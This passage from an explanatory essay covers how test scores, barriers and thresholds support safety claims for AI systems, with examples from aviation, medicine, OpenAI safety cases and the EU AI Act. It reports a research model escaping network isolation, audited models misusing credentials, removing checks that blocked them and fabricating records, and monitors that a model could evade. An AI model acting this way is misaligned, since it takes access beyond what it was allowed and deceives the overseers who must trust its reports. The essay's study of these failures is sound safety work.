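where ε is the largest acceptable error in the estimate and δ is the probability of a larger one. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001, which gives 26,393 images. The samples have to be independent, so 12 images of one approach to one sign don't count as 12.

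### When the misses come together

Now suppose that one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in all 12 images, while it still recognises the others 90% of the time. This variation is invented. The average hit rate is

0.999 × 0.9 = 0.8991,

which is almost unchanged. But the probability of a missed sign is

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00005 = 0.00105,

about five times the objective. If the network did slightly better on the other signs, with a hit rate of 90.1%, its average would be exactly 90% and it would meet Pai's requirement for single images.

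A test of 26,393 images wouldn't reveal the problem, even if every image showed a different sign. The tester would expect about 2,639 misses without the faded signs and 2,663 with them. That is a difference of about 24, and chance alone typically shifts the count by about 49.

Less extreme patterns can cause the system to miss more signs. Suppose that 5% of approaches happen in fog, where the network recognises a sign in only half of the images, and that it recognises the sign in 92.1% of images the rest of the time. The average is again 90%. The system misses about 1.9% of signs, which is nearly 100 times the objective, and almost all of these misses happen in fog.

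Pai acknowledges that the misses are not independent, because the 12 images show the same scene moments apart and the network always gives the same answer to the same image. Pai argues that the binomial model is used only to set the requirements. To check the finished system, a developer has to test it on realistic, correlated images rather than rely on the binomial model.

The defence works only if the developer tests for missed signs directly. Pai argues that the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction", but the construction assumes independence. The foggy detector meets the requirement for single images and still fails the objective. One of Pai's other requirements is the objective itself, so a developer who verifies the whole list would catch this failure, but one who checks only the 90% requirement would miss it.

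A direct test needs about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign to show, with 95% confidence, that the system meets the objective. In the example with faded signs, the detector would miss about 16 signs in that many approaches, so the tester would almost certainly notice. But a detector that misses one sign in 20,000 has only a 47% chance of passing this test. The developer should therefore plan for a longer one, which would need about 24,000 approaches to allow for one miss.

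### What each kind of measure can support

The sign detector has at least three scores: the share of images in which the network finds the sign, the number of detections in each approach, and the share of approaches in which the system confirms the sign. These scores support different conclusions, as do closeness measures in general.

| Conclusion | Measures that can support it | What else the argument needs |
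|---|---|---|
| The new version is better than the old one | Pass rates, shares of correct parts and distances, all on the same cases | Separate results for severe errors and for each important situation |
| A serious failure may be getting closer | Steps completed, near failures, formal margins | Evidence that the near failures and the serious failure have the same cause |
| A failure happens less often than a given limit | Pass rates on random samples from real use, estimates of rare failures | An accurate judge and stable conditions of use |
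| The harm can't exceed a given amount | Distances and margins with a known relation to harm, enforced limits on actions | Proof that the relation or the limit holds in every permitted situation |

Engineers can use the share of images to compare networks. If one network finds the signs in 93% of images and another in 88% of the same images, they have a good reason to develop the first one further. But as the fog example shows, they don't yet know which network would miss fewer signs.

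The number of detections in an approach can give an early warning. If misses are independent and the hit rate is 90%, the network would find the sign in exactly six images about once in 2,000 approaches. Such an approach is a near failure, because with one more miss the crew would not have been warned. If 50 approaches out of 10,000 come that close, when independent misses would produce about five, the misses are clustering. A single approach with no detections at all would be even stronger evidence of clustering, because independent misses would produce one only about once in a trillion approaches.

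To put an upper limit on how often the network misses a sign, the tester has to count whole approaches under conditions that match real airports. Estimates based on near failures could reduce the number of approaches needed, but they would leave out the faded signs, which the network never recognises.

The harm from a missed sign depends on whether another aircraft is on the taxiway, how fast both are moving and what the pilots do, and none of these scores limits it. Severity weights help a developer decide which failures need the strictest limits, but giving a collision a weight of 10,000 doesn't make it rarer or milder.

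### Barriers outside the model

The pilots in Pai's example affect the argument more than any improvement in the network could. Because the pilots are the main protection, a test of 15,000 approaches can support the objective. If nobody were watching for signs and a miss could lead directly to a fatal collision, engineers would have to aim for closer to one failure in a billion hours, which no test could confirm.

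Software barriers can play the same role for AI agents. If a bank gives an agent an account holding $100 and refuses any payment beyond that, the agent can't lose more than $100 of the owner's money through that account, whatever its pass rate. A hospital could likewise set its dispensing cabinet to reject any dose above 10 mg of a drug whose correct dose is 5 mg. The cabinet would have stopped all ten of Assistant A's tenfold overdoses. The cabinet is also much easier to test than the assistant, because engineers can send it thousands of test orders for overdoses in an afternoon and read the few lines of code that contain the rule.

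Such a limit covers only the harms its designers thought of. The cabinet would let through a dose of 8 mg for a child who can tolerate only 1 mg, or the right amount of the wrong drug. A thousand agents with $100 each could still lose $100,000 between them.

Several barriers together can make a disaster very unlikely if they fail independently. Suppose pilots overlook one sign in 1,000 and the detector misses 2 in 10,000. If those failures are independent, both miss the same sign once in five million. But if the detector's misses all happen in fog so thick that the pilots can't see the signs either, both miss the same sign 2 times in 10,000.

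Independence is particularly doubtful when the barrier must contain a capable AI system. A dispensing cabinet has to stop occasional slips, but a persistent agent may try many routes until it finds a gap. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports that on 20 September 2026 a research model in training at OpenAI used a configuration flaw to get past the company's network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control system that can stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. The system is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research projects don't each need their own off switch.

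OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the rest of these barriers. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, in restricted environments on isolated virtual machines, and monitors them. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out, which is a sensible way to look for gaps that a similar model might find. Failed attempts only show that those models didn't find a gap with the time and tools they had.

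### OpenAI's safety cases

A safety case is a single document that sets out the scores, the barriers and the steps that connect them to the claim, so that a critic can challenge each step. Safety cases are well established in industries such as nuclear power, and some AI developers have begun to use them.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents where a model misbehaved. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become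 more capable.

By November, OpenAI had added safety cases to its process. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. During research, when OpenAI knows least about a model's behaviour, the argument relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains more access to the outside world, the argument relies more on the model itself and on the product's controls. OpenAI says the requirements slow its releases, and that it held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

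Test scores are one source of evidence among several. OpenAI plans to make adversarial auditing a core source of evidence for its safety cases. In these audits, AI agents with a large computing budget repeatedly vary a task to find conditions in which a model misbehaves. They have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and made up replacement records without telling the user. One such finding is enough to refute a claim that a model never does these things, but developers still need random samples to support claims about how often it does them. OpenAI also warns that the evidence for one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

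Outside assessors are examining some of the same questions. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by thezvi reports that Apollo Research is sending a team of six to work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, which Apollo calls subversion. It will assess four claims: that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

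Apollo states none of these claims as a probability, but the one about internal use could be expressed that way. If OpenAI had records of a million comparable runs and its monitors had flagged no attempts, the upper limit on the rate of attempts would be 3 in a million for perfect monitors and 6 in a million for monitors that catch half of all attempts at random. The calculation fails if a model can tell which attempts the monitors will miss, so the absence of flagged attempts is weak evidence unless the claim about detectable reasoning holds.

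### Accuracy and robustness under Article 15

The EU AI Act will require some developers to publish their scores. Its Article 15 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or act as safety components in medical devices. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Providers must also state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which measures they used.

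The article sets no minimum score and prescribes no measure. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The sellers of the two medication assistants could truthfully declare accuracies of 99% and 95% without mentioning the tenfold overdoses. Other parts of the article are closer to a safety argument. They require systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which providers may achieve with backups or fail-safe plans, and to resist attempts to manipulate them.

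An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), this was because of delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The duties will apply from the new dates even if the standards are late again. High-risk systems in use before the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

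The first official standard is now available, but Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management, which falls under a different article. Providers therefore have little official guidance on what accuracy is "appropriate". Article 15 also would not directly set the requirements for Pai's sign detector. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the Act applies to civil aviation only in a limited way and leaves aviation law to incorporate the requirements.

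### A proposal for setting the required pass rate

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose a way to turn "appropriate" into a number that software can check before every release. The required pass rate on a set of robustness tests is

required rate = max(floor, declared baseline − tolerated drop).

The floor comes from a published benchmark or, when one exists, an official standard. The baseline is the rate the provider stated in its technical documentation, and the tolerated drop is the largest decline the provider considers acceptable. If the floor is 90%, the baseline 97% and the tolerated drop 2 points, the required rate is 95%. The software blocks a release that is below the required rate, and records all three numbers with their sources so an auditor can dispute them.

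Paul and Nandy tried their framework on two company systems and compared it with a manual audit. On a chatbot that gave regulated advice, it reproduced all eight of the auditors' findings in 18 hours of work instead of 72. One finding shows why repeated checks matter. The company rebuilt the chatbot's document collection every week, and over six weeks the share of test questions on which the chatbot made things up rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. Nobody had ordered a new assessment because the model hadn't changed. The framework detected the first rebuild because it compares the current collection with the one from the last assessment.

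The formula gives providers a reason to declare a low baseline. Suppose one provider declares a baseline of 97% and another declares 91%, with the same floor and tolerated drop as before. The first has to reach 95% and the second only 90%. If both systems now score 93%, the first provider fails and the second passes. Customers may favour the provider with the higher declared baseline, which offsets this incentive a little, but a regulator that cares about safety should rely mainly on the floor.

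Whether a system meets a required rate also depends on the mix of cases in the test. The other system in the study wrote marketing texts, and its safety filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful outputs but let through 34% of subtly misleading claims. In a test with equal numbers of both kinds, the filter would stop 82.6%. If nine out of ten cases were openly harmful, it would stop 95.9%. The same filter would therefore fail a 95% requirement in the first test and pass it in the second. Paul and Nandy's framework reports results for each type of attack separately, and it would be safer to set a required rate for each type as well.

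### Fixed thresholds

The best reason to set a numerical threshold in advance is that it is harder to change afterwards. A developer that has spent months on a model will be tempted to accept a disappointing result, but with a written threshold it must either change the rule openly or delay the release. A fixed threshold also lets outsiders check the decision. Without one, two auditors could disagree about whether a score of 93% is "appropriate", and neither would have to explain why.

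Critics can reply that the number is often a guess. Paul and Nandy say that their thresholds currently rest on expert judgement, and warn that a system that passes has met only the criteria someone wrote into the software. A precise threshold can make the guess look like a scientific finding. It also gives developers a target to optimise for, which affects the score in the ways described earlier. Osogami's proposed limit on the number of unsupervised actions has a similar problem, because an agent can stay within the limit and still do something disastrous.

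Pai's derivation partly answers this criticism, because anyone can trace the network's seemingly arbitrary 90% requirement back to an accepted limit on missed signs and dispute each step. A required pass rate taken from a benchmark or the provider's earlier score has no such link to harm. It can show that a system hasn't become worse, which is useful when a company changes its product every week, but the system may not have been safe to begin with.

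A system whose true pass rate is close to the threshold can pass or fail by chance. Suppose the required rate is 95% and a system's true rate is 93%. On a test of 200 cases, it will reach 95% about one time in six. If the developer can retry with new cases, the system's chance of passing within five attempts is 60%. The rule should therefore specify the number of cases and the number of attempts allowed. It should also require the lower end of the range of plausible pass rates, not just the measured rate, to meet the threshold. A system that passed 191 of 200 cases has a measured rate of 95.5%, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as 92%.

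For the worst harms, the right threshold may be so strict that no feasible test can show that a system meets it. Regulators could choose a looser threshold that developers can test, but then they would be accepting more risk because the looser threshold is easier to test. They could instead keep the strict limit on the harm and require barriers that reduce how much the model has to contribute to safety, as the pilots do for the sign detector. If the developer can't provide such barriers, the strict limit is a reason not to allow that use.
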